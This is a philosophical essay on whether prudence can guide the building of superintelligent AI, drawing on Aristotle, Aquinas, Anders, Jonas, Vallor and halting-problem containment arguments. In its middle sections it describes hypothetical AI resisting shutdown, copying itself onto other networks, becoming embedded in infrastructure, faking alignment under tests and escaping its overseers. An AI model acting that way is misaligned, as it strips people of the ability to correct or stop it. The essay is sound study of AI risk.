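# Can prudence guide the development of an AI that exceeds human intelligence in every domain?

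## What is prudence, and what would it have to guide?

Prudence is practical wisdom: the ability to deliberate well about uncertain matters, judge rightly in the particular case and act on that judgement. Philosophers since Aristotle have treated it as the virtue of people who run a household, an army or a state. The word now also appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), and a papal encyclical of 2026 calls for prudence in that field. Part of the debate concerns AI that would be more intelligent than people in every domain, which does not yet exist. Some writers argue that nobody could prudently oversee the development of such a system, because human foresight and judgement would fail where its makers needed them most. Others reply that technical checks, gradual steps or well-designed institutions could make up for those limits.

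The dispute mixes two questions: whether people can prudently guide the development of such a system, and whether they can oversee it once it exists. The answers can differ. A government that studied the prospect and decided against building the system would have guided development prudently, and there would be nothing to oversee. A laboratory that rushed might, by luck, build a system that readily accepted correction, but the laboratory would still have been imprudent.

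### Neither science nor craft

The classical account of prudence comes from Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which distinguishes the ways the mind reaches truth. English translators render his word *phronesis* as either "practical wisdom" or "prudence", from the Latin *prudentia*.

Aristotle holds that scientific knowledge concerns things that cannot be otherwise. A geometer can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, so there is nothing to deliberate about. People deliberate only about things that could be otherwise and that they can affect. Prudence therefore cannot be a science, since no one can prove what to do the way one proves a theorem.

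Craft (*techne*), like prudence, deals with things that could be otherwise, but it is skill in making, and its purpose is the finished product, such as a house or statue. Prudence concerns action, and good action is its own end. Aristotle illustrates the difference with deliberate mistakes. A craftsman who errs on purpose is better at his craft than one who errs by accident, since he evidently knew how to do the work properly. But someone who knowingly takes the wrong course of action is less prudent than someone who takes it by mistake. Training a large AI model is a craft in this sense, so a laboratory can be very good at it and still be poor at judging whether it ought to make the model.

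Prudence also requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths, because every action happens in a particular situation. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He adds that a young man can become an excellent mathematician, since the objects of mathematics exist by abstraction, but that people do not expect to find a prudent young man, because familiarity with particulars takes years to acquire. Berberich and Diepold (2018) apply the passage to computers in *The Virtuous Machine*, arguing that a machine cannot have practical wisdom before it has learned from realistic data. The passage applies just as well to the people who build the machines, since the mathematical brilliance that AI research rewards is not evidence of prudence.

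Aristotle distinguishes prudence from cleverness, which he defines as the power to achieve whatever goal one has set. He thinks cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble but is mere smartness when the goal is bad. Prudence requires both cleverness and the right goal, and he concludes that nobody can be prudent without being good. A machine could therefore be cleverer than every human, and whether it had any prudence would still be an open question.

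Aristotle holds that deliberating well requires getting the end, the manner and the time right. A person who reaches the right action through a false premise has not deliberated well. So a good outcome does not prove that a choice was prudent. A company that releases a dangerous system in the mistaken belief that it is harmless has not acted prudently, even if by luck no harm follows.

### Aquinas's eight parts

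Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted most of this and made it more systematic. *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself* (New Advent), which opens his treatise on the virtue, divides prudence into three acts. Counsel is inquiry into what one might do, judgement is the assessment of what that inquiry finds, and command is the application of the judgement to action. Aquinas considers command the chief act, so a person who takes good counsel and judges soundly but fails to act has only an imperfect prudence.

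Aquinas also calls the prudence of the businessman and the sailor imperfect, because they find good means to an end that is good but partial. The "prudent robber" has false prudence, since his end only looks good. A firm that brings a model safely to market may well have the businessman's imperfect prudence. Deciding whether anyone should create a machine that outthinks all of humanity involves wider ends than a firm's, and is closer to what Aquinas calls political prudence, which looks to the common good.

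In New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence*, Aquinas lists eight things a person needs in order to do all this well. He compares them to the walls, roof and foundations of a house, because all of them must be present for an act of prudence to be complete. Aquinas (1947) gives each its own article in *The Summa Theologica*. The first five below concern knowing, and the last three concern putting knowledge to use.

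- Memory is the store of past cases from which a person learns what happens for the most part.
- Understanding is a right grasp of the starting points, including the particular end in view.
- Docility is readiness to learn from others, which even learned people need, since no one can consider every particular alone.
- Shrewdness is quickness in finding the right answer for oneself, and it becomes a necessity when events leave no time for long counsel.
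- Reason is the good use of inference, from what one knows to what one has to decide.
- Foresight is the ordering of present actions towards a distant end.
- Circumspection is attention to circumstances that can spoil a good means, as when a show of affection fails because the other person suspects flattery.
- Caution is guarding against the evils that come mixed with goods, and against obstacles to acting well.

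Foresight ranks first among the eight parts of prudence. Aquinas derives the name "prudence" from it and holds that the other parts exist so that a person can direct something rightly to its end. An overseer who could not foresee what a system would do would therefore lack the principal part of prudence, even with all the others. Docility, the readiness to learn from others, raises a different puzzle, since a developer's best-informed adviser might itself be an AI.

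In question 47, Aquinas considers the objection that prudence cannot be about particulars, because prudence is a kind of reason, particulars are infinite in number, and reason cannot comprehend an infinity. He accepts that human reason cannot take in every particular, and that this is why people's counsels are uncertain. But he answers that experience reduces the infinity to a limited number of things that happen as a general rule, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. A ship's pilot, for example, needs to know how a particular coast behaves in an autumn gale, but does not need to predict every wave. Even then the pilot cannot be certain, and Aquinas thinks that a prudent person always stays somewhat watchful, because things could still turn out otherwise.

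Aquinas's answer to the worry about infinity has a limit, which he states in his discussion of caution. Some evils happen often, and reason can grasp them and guard against them. Others happen rarely and by chance. Because these are infinite in number, no one can take sufficient precautions against them, and prudence can at most prepare people to suffer less from them. His answer therefore holds to the extent that people have experience of similar cases. It is a good answer for pilots and physicians, who have many such cases to draw on, but the makers of the first system of a new kind have fewer.

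### Caution, self-interest and the precautionary principle

In everyday English, "prudent" often just means "careful". On the older account, caution is one of the eight parts of prudence, and a person can have too much of it. Aristotle repeats a saying that one should deliberate slowly but act quickly on the conclusion, and Aquinas attributes excessive worry to excessive fear and distrust. Someone who always finds a reason to wait fails in command, the chief act of prudence. A prudent developer might decide to stop, or might equally decide to hurry up with a safeguard, and the word "prudent" alone does not determine which.

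Modern philosophers often use the term differently, calling a reason "prudential" when it concerns the agent's own good. Prudence in this sense is rational self-interest over a lifetime. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who reports that people credit a man who looks after his own interests with practical wisdom and consider politicians busybodies. Aristotle doubts this view, because perhaps no one's own good can exist without a household and a form of government. Aquinas rejects it, arguing that right reason judges the common good to be better than the good of one person.

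A decision about AI can be prudent in one sense and imprudent in the other. If a company expects its rivals to build a superhuman system no matter what it does, it may have a strong self-interested reason to build one first, and a philosopher could correctly call that reason prudential. But whether joining the race is prudent in the sense of Aristotle and Aquinas depends on how the race affects everyone else. From here on, "prudence" has this older sense.

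The precautionary principle is a rule of policy, best known from environmental law. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Officials can write such a rule in advance and apply it to cases they have never seen. Prudence is the capacity to judge each case as it arises, including whether the rule fits it. A prudent government might well adopt the precautionary principle for AI, but it might also face a case in which delay does more damage than going ahead, and it would need something other than the principle to recognise that case.

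### The system and the decisions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses an economic definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Franzen reports that in September 2026 OpenAI judged, by this definition, that its own model GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

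Superintelligence is a much stronger notion, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain, including strategy and social skill. The difference matters for prudence because people have experience supervising only others about as able as themselves and specialists who surpass them at one thing, such as surgeons or chess players. No one has supervised anything that surpassed them at everything, including supervision.

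Oversight means monitoring a system, judging what it does and being able to correct or stop it. All three are necessary, so noticing a fault without being able to correct or stop the system does not count as oversight. The overseer may be a person, an institution or a weaker AI.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Berberich and Diepold trace the concern, which is older than the term, to a 1960 paper by Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Wiener imagined a machine that acted so fast and so irrevocably that people could not intervene before it had finished. In that case, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. People who can intervene can notice the trouble a badly stated purpose causes and correct it, but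 people who cannot must get the purpose right beforehand.

Prudence might govern four decisions about a superintelligence:

1. Whether to build it at all.
2. When to build it, which includes what people should know or have in place first.
3. By what steps to build it: how large a jump in ability to make at once, and what to check before the next one.
4. How to supervise the result.

The first three are part of guiding development, and the fourth is part of oversight. Different people are responsible for them. Engineers choose many of the steps, executives set the dates, and a government can forbid the whole project or leave it alone. Talking about whether "we" can be prudent tends to obscure who is responsible for what.

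Supervision is the last of the four decisions in time, but anyone deciding whether to build must already have thought about it. Aristotle says that no one deliberates about the past, and he quotes the poet Agathon as saying that even a god cannot undo what has been done. Engineers can correct most technical mistakes by recalling the product or rebuilding the bridge. But a superintelligence's escape from its overseers might be impossible to correct, in which case the decision about how to supervise it could not wait until the system was running. Aristotle also says that nobody deliberates about what he cannot do. If supervising such a system turned out to be impossible, prudence could not guide how to do it, and avoiding the error would depend entirely on the first three decisions.

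At the end of November 2026, the best AI systems are far ahead of nearly everyone in some domains, but no one has shown that they are ahead in every domain. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi relays an OpenAI researcher's claim that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". In his own opinion, the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Some of the users he cites are delighted with the model, but others have also found it uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on a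 benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, but still calls it bad at software engineering. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Those figures come with no human score for comparison, and none of these benchmarks is designed to measure strategy or social skill in general.

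## What is the argument that human limits rule out prudent oversight?

The argument supposes that someone sets out to build a system that surpasses people in every domain. Its defenders compare what the builders would have to do to be prudent with what they would still be able to do given such a machine. The version below combines steps that different writers have defended separately since the 1950s.

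1. People can guide a development prudently only if they can foresee the consequences that matter.
2. They must also be able to judge competently what the system does.
3. They need relevant experience.
4. They must be able to correct their mistakes.
5. A system superior to people in every domain would deprive them of all four.
6. Therefore no one can prudently guide the development of such a system.

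### Which premises carry the weight

The demands for foresight, judgement and experience come almost directly from Aquinas. He does not list correction as a part of prudence, but it belongs with them because even prudent people make mistakes.

Experience matters mainly because it improves foresight and judgement. The engineers who sent the first probes to the Moon had no earlier Moon flights to learn from, but they could calculate the path using Newton's mechanics. If a comparably powerful theory existed for advanced AI, its developers could manage without precedents. Nobody has such a theory, so the lack of precedents weakens developers' foresight and judgement.

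Foresight and correction can partly substitute for each other, which is why Wiener wanted people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose if they could not interrupt it. The argument is therefore strongest where both fail, and it depends heavily on the claim that people could not correct a superior system. If they always could, poor foresight would make the project expensive and unpleasant, but not necessarily imprudent.

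The fifth premise combines several claims, and each needs its own defence. Anyone who could predict every move of a far better chess player could play those moves and would be just as good. Similarly, a person who could not have devised a plan may fail to notice its flaws. People would lack experience with the system simply because it would be the first of its kind.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe how correction might fail. They begin with instrumental convergence, the thesis popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A system with a badly specified goal would thus have a reason to resist its makers' attempts to shut it down or change the goal. A superintelligence could also foresee such an attempt.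 It might already have copied itself to other networks, or become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that switching it off would disrupt a whole society.

On this account, superior ability gives the system only the means to resist correction, and the motive comes from instrumental convergence. If a system exceeded people at everything and still accepted correction, a disposition researchers call corrigibility, its makers could still repair their mistakes. The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that the makers cannot count on building a corrigible system.

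### Power ahead of imagination and foresight

In the earliest of the modern sources, *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can now produce more than they can imagine or feel. He wrote the same year that people's capacity to feel "limps behind" their deeds (quoted in Dawsey 2026). He called modern man an inverted Faust. Faust suffered because his longings were boundless but his knowledge and power were finite, while people with a hydrogen bomb have the power but cannot take in what it would do. Anders wrote that someone can repent of one murder but not of a million. He thought this made the larger crime easier to commit, because the inhibitions that hold a killer back depend on some sense of the consequences.

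Anders named this mismatch the Promethean gap. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists several versions of it, including the gap between production and imagination and the gap between knowledge and conscience. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies the idea to the "powerful AI" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

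A hydrogen bomb has no intelligence, though, and the people who built it understood fairly well what it would do to a city. On Anders's account, they lacked an adequate response to what they knew. This gap between knowledge and response would impair people's judgement about whether to build something even if it were unintelligent. Anders also did not think that leaving the decision to calculating machines would solve the problem. Such machines work out how to reach a goal, and he complained that their operators stop asking whether the goal is right. He proposed training the moral imagination instead. He did not know whether people could stretch it far enough, and he thought they could find out only by trying repeatedly.

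Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, turned the diagnosis into a claim about knowledge in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He observed that older systems of ethics dealt with acts whose good or bad effects were close at hand. An ordinary person of good will could know enough to act well, and nobody blamed him for unintended remote effects. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, last for generations and often cannot be reversed. They also accumulate, so each change alters the conditions for the next. People therefore keep entering unprecedented situations where past experience cannot help them, and their power to predict lags behind their power to act.

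Jonas thus supports three parts of the argument (the failure of foresight, the lack of experience and irreparable mistakes) without assuming a machine superior to humans. His examples are damage to the biosphere, life extension, behaviour control with drugs or electrodes, and genetic engineering.

Jonas derives duties from this predicament rather than concluding that people must give up on acting responsibly. The first is to seek knowledge that matches the scale of what one's actions can cause. Since nobody can fully do so, people must also admit their ignorance. Ignorance of the ultimate consequences then becomes a reason for restraint, which he calls "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself". Jonas places a new imperative above these duties, which is to act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He addresses it to public policy more than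 to individuals, and he worries that representative governments will not follow it, because they answer to present interests and the unborn have no lobby. His later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, gives forecasts of disaster special weight in such decisions. A developer who held back for these reasons would be exercising prudence in the older sense of the word.

### Machines beyond prediction

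Neither Anders nor Jonas explains why a machine's intelligence in particular should defeat its makers. One explanation goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, Good proposed that an AI able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each gain made the next easier, and might fairly soon become far more intelligent than any person. If Good was right, what overseers had learned about one version might be out of date by the next, and they would have less and less time to correct anything.

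Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the prospect its best-known name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The introduction to a reprint, *What is the Singularity?*, summarizes his view as the claim that no current model of reality can predict what lies beyond that point. When the thirty years ended in 2023, no one could show that any machine was superior to humans in every domain. Vinge may have been wrong only about the date, but that error is still a small example of the poor foresight that proponents of the argument allege.

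Vinge thought that human competitiveness made the arrival of superhuman intelligence inevitable. Yet he also held that people, because they start the process, have some freedom to set the initial conditions and make it happen in less harmful ways. On this view, people might guide the development a little even if they could do nothing about the result.

### Vallor's reply

The philosopher Shannon Vallor accepts that the future has become hard to see but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Twenty-First-Century Virtue*, a chapter of her 2016 book on technology and the virtues, she uses the term "acute technosocial opacity" for this condition, in which emerging technologies have such complex and destabilising effects around the world that nobody can make out the shape of the human future. Raicu, in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, quotes her as writing that no ethical framework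 can cut through this opacity and that its causes will probably multiply.

According to a review of *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vallor thinks that opacity most harms theories that rely on predicting consequences or following fixed rules. It harms practical wisdom less, because practical wisdom means responding well to situations as they arise. She therefore sees opacity as a reason to cultivate it. She compares the virtues people need for this to a blind man's cane and lists twelve of them, including humility, flexibility and courage, which she defines as intelligent fear and hope about the dangers and opportunities of new technology.

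Her reply exposes a weakness in the premise about foresight. If foresight means accurate prediction, the premise is false, because people can be prudent about a war or a marriage without knowing how it will turn out. Foresight in Aquinas's more modest sense is possible under considerable uncertainty. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that a superintelligence would leave people with too little foresight even in this sense.

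A cane helps a blind person who walks slowly, because it touches an obstacle before they fall over it. It would be little use at the speed of a car. Vallor's own cases are social media, surveillance, robots and human enhancement, where much of the harm appears gradually and people can change course. A system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to change course is a different sort of case, and her book is not chiefly about such systems.

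People may also be unable to acquire the virtues in time. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people learn virtue from examples they trust, within communities, and that social change has been weakening such communities for generations. Vallor argues, in a passage quoted in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, that people acquire virtues by practice, so automated reasoning that crowds out the practice leads to "moral deskilling". An overseer who let an AI make more and more of the decisions could lose the skill to judge them well just when they became harder.

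### How impossible is it?

The argument concludes that no one can guide the AI's development prudently, but "cannot" covers several kinds of obstacle. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can trisect every angle with a ruler and compass. Nobody could cure tuberculosis in 1850 because doctors did not yet know enough. A gambler is unlikely to finish a year at the roulette table richer than he began, though it is possible.

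Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes the strongest version of this argument in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece that predates the release of GPT-5. He asserts that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution, because any safeguard would work only with some probability and a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. He relies mainly on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who found that people cannot understand how present AI works or predict what it will do.

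That finding is about present knowledge. Doctors in 1850 did not understand tuberculosis, but later doctors did. Hunt needs a further argument to show that people will never understand these systems. Some writers have tried to provide one with theorems about the limits of what any computer can calculate, but Hunt's article does not.

Hunt also holds oversight to a standard of perfection. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that the real world offers no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough". The classical account of prudence supports Leike here, because it never required certainty. Still, the standard has to rise with the stakes. People accept a one per cent chance of failure in a kitchen appliance, but they should not accept it in a machine that could end human history.

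Even Yampolskiy does not quite hold the strongest version of the argument. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent, so he accepts that control is possible and is arguing about how likely it is. Hunt's own guess was a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. The article gives no calculation for either estimate.

The argument that prudent oversight is impossible with present knowledge is much stronger. Swoboda and colleagues note that large models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and that developers still understand little of how the models work. The tools researchers use to explain a model's inner workings sometimes produce plausible but misleading explanations. Jonas is harder to classify because he thinks the lag between predictive knowledge and technical power is more than temporary, but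 he has no formal proof that knowledge cannot catch up.

The prudent response depends on which of these versions is correct. If oversight is impossible in principle, further safety research cannot prepare anyone to build the system, and the only prudent choice is not to build it. If the obstacle is ignorance, it is prudent to learn more first, and a later generation might reasonably go ahead. If success is merely unlikely, people have to estimate the odds, consider how bad failure would be, and find out whether anyone can improve the odds.

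### Foreseeing what, and overseeing what?

A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can confidently predict who will win without knowing what the grandmaster's next move will be. Likewise, an airline passenger expects to land in Lisbon without being able to predict the pilot's hand movements. In both cases, the expert's skill makes the outcome easier to predict, even though the observer can't predict the individual acts that lead to it.

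This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the more capable party is trying to achieve. People who knew a superintelligence's goals might foresee a good deal about the results, even if its methods surprised them. The premise about foresight therefore depends as much on ignorance of the machine's goals as on its intelligence, but the numbered argument does not mention goals. Limited foresight may still be enough to justify holding back. Jonas says that all people can really know about the remote effects of technology is "their extremism", and one can know that an outcome will be enormous without knowing whether it will be good.

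Another problem with the argument is that its fifth premise describes what people couldn't do once a superior system existed, while its conclusion is about guiding that system's development. For most of that development, there is no superior system to outwit anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues make this distinction when they examine the claim that humanity will pass several "checkpoints" at which it could still stop a catastrophe. They doubt the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, such as refusing it access to weapons or switching it off, because they expect it to find a way round them. They consider the earlier checkpoint, which the psychologist Steven Pinker described as "don't build one", more promising. To use it, people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about both.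 They cite a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading laboratory joined, and the laboratories went on to build more powerful models.

These obstacles are serious, but they don't depend on the machine's superior intelligence. People have also failed to see dangers and to agree on responses in fisheries and mortgage lending.

To support a conclusion about development, the argument needs another premise, that people can prudently build only what they can expect to oversee. This is plausible, even though few people think it imprudent for parents to raise children whom they will one day be unable to control. Parents can draw on long human experience of how children turn out, and a single child who turns out badly rarely endangers everyone. With the premise added, the conclusion is that no one can prudently *complete* the development of such a system. People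 could still guide it prudently by stopping it. Some writers call for a ban, and they assume that people can at least judge whether to stop.

### Does "in every domain" make sense?

Other critics reject the argument's starting assumption. An essay in Persuasion against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence argues that no one can measure intelligence objectively and compare it between machines and people. It describes calling something intelligent as a subjective judgement, like calling it beautiful, and cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who in 1983 distinguished several kinds of intelligence, including linguistic, musical and interpersonal. Passing the bar exam mostly shows that a machine can recall the law, and practising law takes more than that.

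This is a fair complaint about some of the language in the debate. Hunt, for instance, imagines a superintelligence with an IQ of a million or more, then adds that a human test scale would be meaningless for it.

However, the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Suppose that intelligence consists of n separate abilities, with a person's levels written as h₁, h₂, … hₙ and the machine's as m₁, m₂, … mₙ. Ranking the two overall would normally require deciding how much each ability counts, and people will disagree about that. But if mᵢ is greater than hᵢ for every i, the machine ranks higher under any choice of positive weights. Assuming superiority "in every domain" therefore avoids the disagreement about weights, though it still requires a list of the domains and some way of comparing performance within each.

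In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor challenges a definition by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, that superhuman AI "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She asks whether everything a human being does is a task. Playing with one's child is intelligent behaviour, she argues, but anyone who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. She adds that "superhuman" ought to mean human but more so, and that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than people. When she put the point to Bengio at a conference, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. Neither quite answered the other, because he was asking what machines might one day be able to do and she was asking whether doing well at tasks amounts to having a human mind.

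If Vallor is right, a machine that surpassed people at every task would still not surpass them in every respect. This matters less for overseers' safety than it seems, because they are in trouble once a system outmatches them at the skills oversight depends on, such as planning, persuasion and computer security, even if it cannot grieve or play. Present systems are already better at some tasks than others, and a later one could well escape its overseers' control while still inferior to them in some domains.

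Vallor's objection is more damaging to the premise about judgement. If moral understanding remains a human strength, people will still be better than machines at judging ends, even after machines become better at finding means. Aristotle's distinction between prudence and cleverness also supports separating these two abilities. The overseers could then say which outcomes were worth having, but they would still need a way to find out whether the machine was producing them.

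Some critics grant that an AI could exceed human intelligence but doubt that this would give it much power. One, writing in Persuasion, expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly all real processes do. That may be so, but it doesn't settle how far above human ability the levelling-off would come. Blake Richards and colleagues, in an article that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion and exploit unknown software flaws. Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence. Defining it as far better than people at strategy and persuasion already grants it most of the ability to get round obstacles, but is not evidence that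 anyone could build it.

### Is human frailty the real danger?

Other critics agree that people are limited and think the limits themselves are the danger. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their case from press commentary but reject its conclusion. The critics argue that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty. Frailty here covers ignorance, bias and forgetfulness, vices such as selfishness and recklessness, and the collective failings of organisations. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties, which they have good reasons to do anyway. The critics conclude that people need not devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

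Vallor makes a related point in her book *The AI Mirror*, in a passage quoted in a Stanford Social Innovation Review piece of the same title. She writes that people are the source of the danger from AI, and that this is good news because it means they have the power to resist.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human frailty causes every danger. Researchers who work separately might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as frailty when traced back far enough, the claim becomes trivially true and gives no guidance about what to fix. Working out which frailties matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to let people set aside. With a superintelligence, people may get only one chance to respond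 correctly.

They also raise the concern that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, which leads back to the numbered argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most eminent researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If the experts cannot agree on whether there is a serious threat, it is hard to be confident that humanity will manage it well.

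Human frailties such as recklessness and wishful thinking do most of their damage while people are deciding whether, when and how to build the AI, and training, law and candid colleagues can help curb them. The gap between human and machine capability would appear later and would remain even for an overseer with no vices, just as a patient and honest chess player still loses to the engine. But such an overseer would be less likely to have let the project get that far without a way to correct the AI.

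## Can people foresee what a more intelligent system will do?

A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can be surer that the grandmaster will win than of what his next move will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website Yudkowsky helped to found, rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

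### How skill makes outcomes predictable

The Elo ratings of chess players put numbers on this. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

The moves are much harder to predict than the result. Suppose a spectator can guess a strong player's next move half the time, which would be impressive. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting forty in a row right is one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. But if the spectator knows only that the stronger player's rating is 800 points higher, they can expect that player to score about 99 points in 100 games.

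Arbital uses a thought experiment to explain how someone can expect a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an opponent writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. An imaginary second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Her predictions of the next move are the same for both machines, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Her forecast of the result must therefore come from knowing that Deep Blue searches for winning moves, rather than from her forecasts of the moves. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought was poor, she should suspect that she has missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue would just be good luck for her.

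Overseers have a similar problem when an AI does something odd. The AI may have made a mistake, found a good step they don't understand, or taken a step towards something they don't want. To tell which, they need to know how capable it is and what it is pursuing.

### The goal has to be known

The Elo formula works because everybody knows that chess players are trying to win. Suppose instead that an observer gives a probability p that a player wants to win, and otherwise expects the player to want to lose. A strong player can nearly always lose on purpose, so the expected score is roughly p × E, where E is the score the formula predicts. With p at 0.9, a lead of 400 points gives 0.82 and a lead of 800 gives 0.89. No lead can raise the score above 0.9, because more skill removes the doubt about whether the player will succeed but not the doubt about the player's goal.

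Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into it, but the developers of today's models train them on examples and feedback, and can't simply look up what goals a model has learned. One unsolved problem, according to Großmann (2026) in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is "goal misgeneralization", in which a model remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Arbital suggests that if a system's past actions keep producing the same result, observers might still infer that the result is one of its goals. They may also learn something about a system without knowing its goal. For example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Instrumental convergence rests on the same reasoning, so people might expect a superintelligence to resist shutdown without knowing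 its final goal.

People cannot infer a system's goal from its behaviour if a different goal would lead to the same behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states that tests can verify a hypothesis about a system's alignment only if no rival hypothesis implies the same probability distribution of test results. A system that shares its makers' aims would produce the same results as one that only acts as if it does when tested. More of the same tests would not distinguish the two, but a different kind of test might.

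In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how many messages a person and an AI would need to exchange to understand each other, meaning that their estimates of some objective agree to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. He assumes that both are perfectly rational and want to cooperate. If they also start with the same prior beliefs, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the number on the order of 1/(δε²), however complicated the task. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a thousand messages, times some constant.

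Nayebi's upper bound without shared priors is on the order of S + 1/(ε²δ²), where S is the number of states the task can be in. A task described by fifty yes-or-no facts has 2^50 states, about a quadrillion. Nayebi doubts that even two people ever have identical priors, and he identifies conditions that make agreement easier. Still, people presumably predict one another as well as they do partly because they start with so much in common. How much of that background an AI acquires by training on human writing is an empirical question that his theorem can't settle.

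### The halting problem

Some computer scientists think foresight fails for a reason that would apply even if people could read a system's entire program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made this argument in a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and a journal version followed five years later.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. If someone claimed to have such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, and run forever otherwise.

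The argument about harm goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-detector. Given any program and any input, it always works out in a finite time whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. T itself cannot affect the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts.
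4. Run the detector on HaltHarm. Its verdict reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T and I, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm-detector.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that nobody can yet certify as safe. The program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden act only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture implies that it never will, but nobody has proved the conjecture since it was proposed in the eighteenth century. Certifying the program as safe would mean proving it.

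To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can do harm. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

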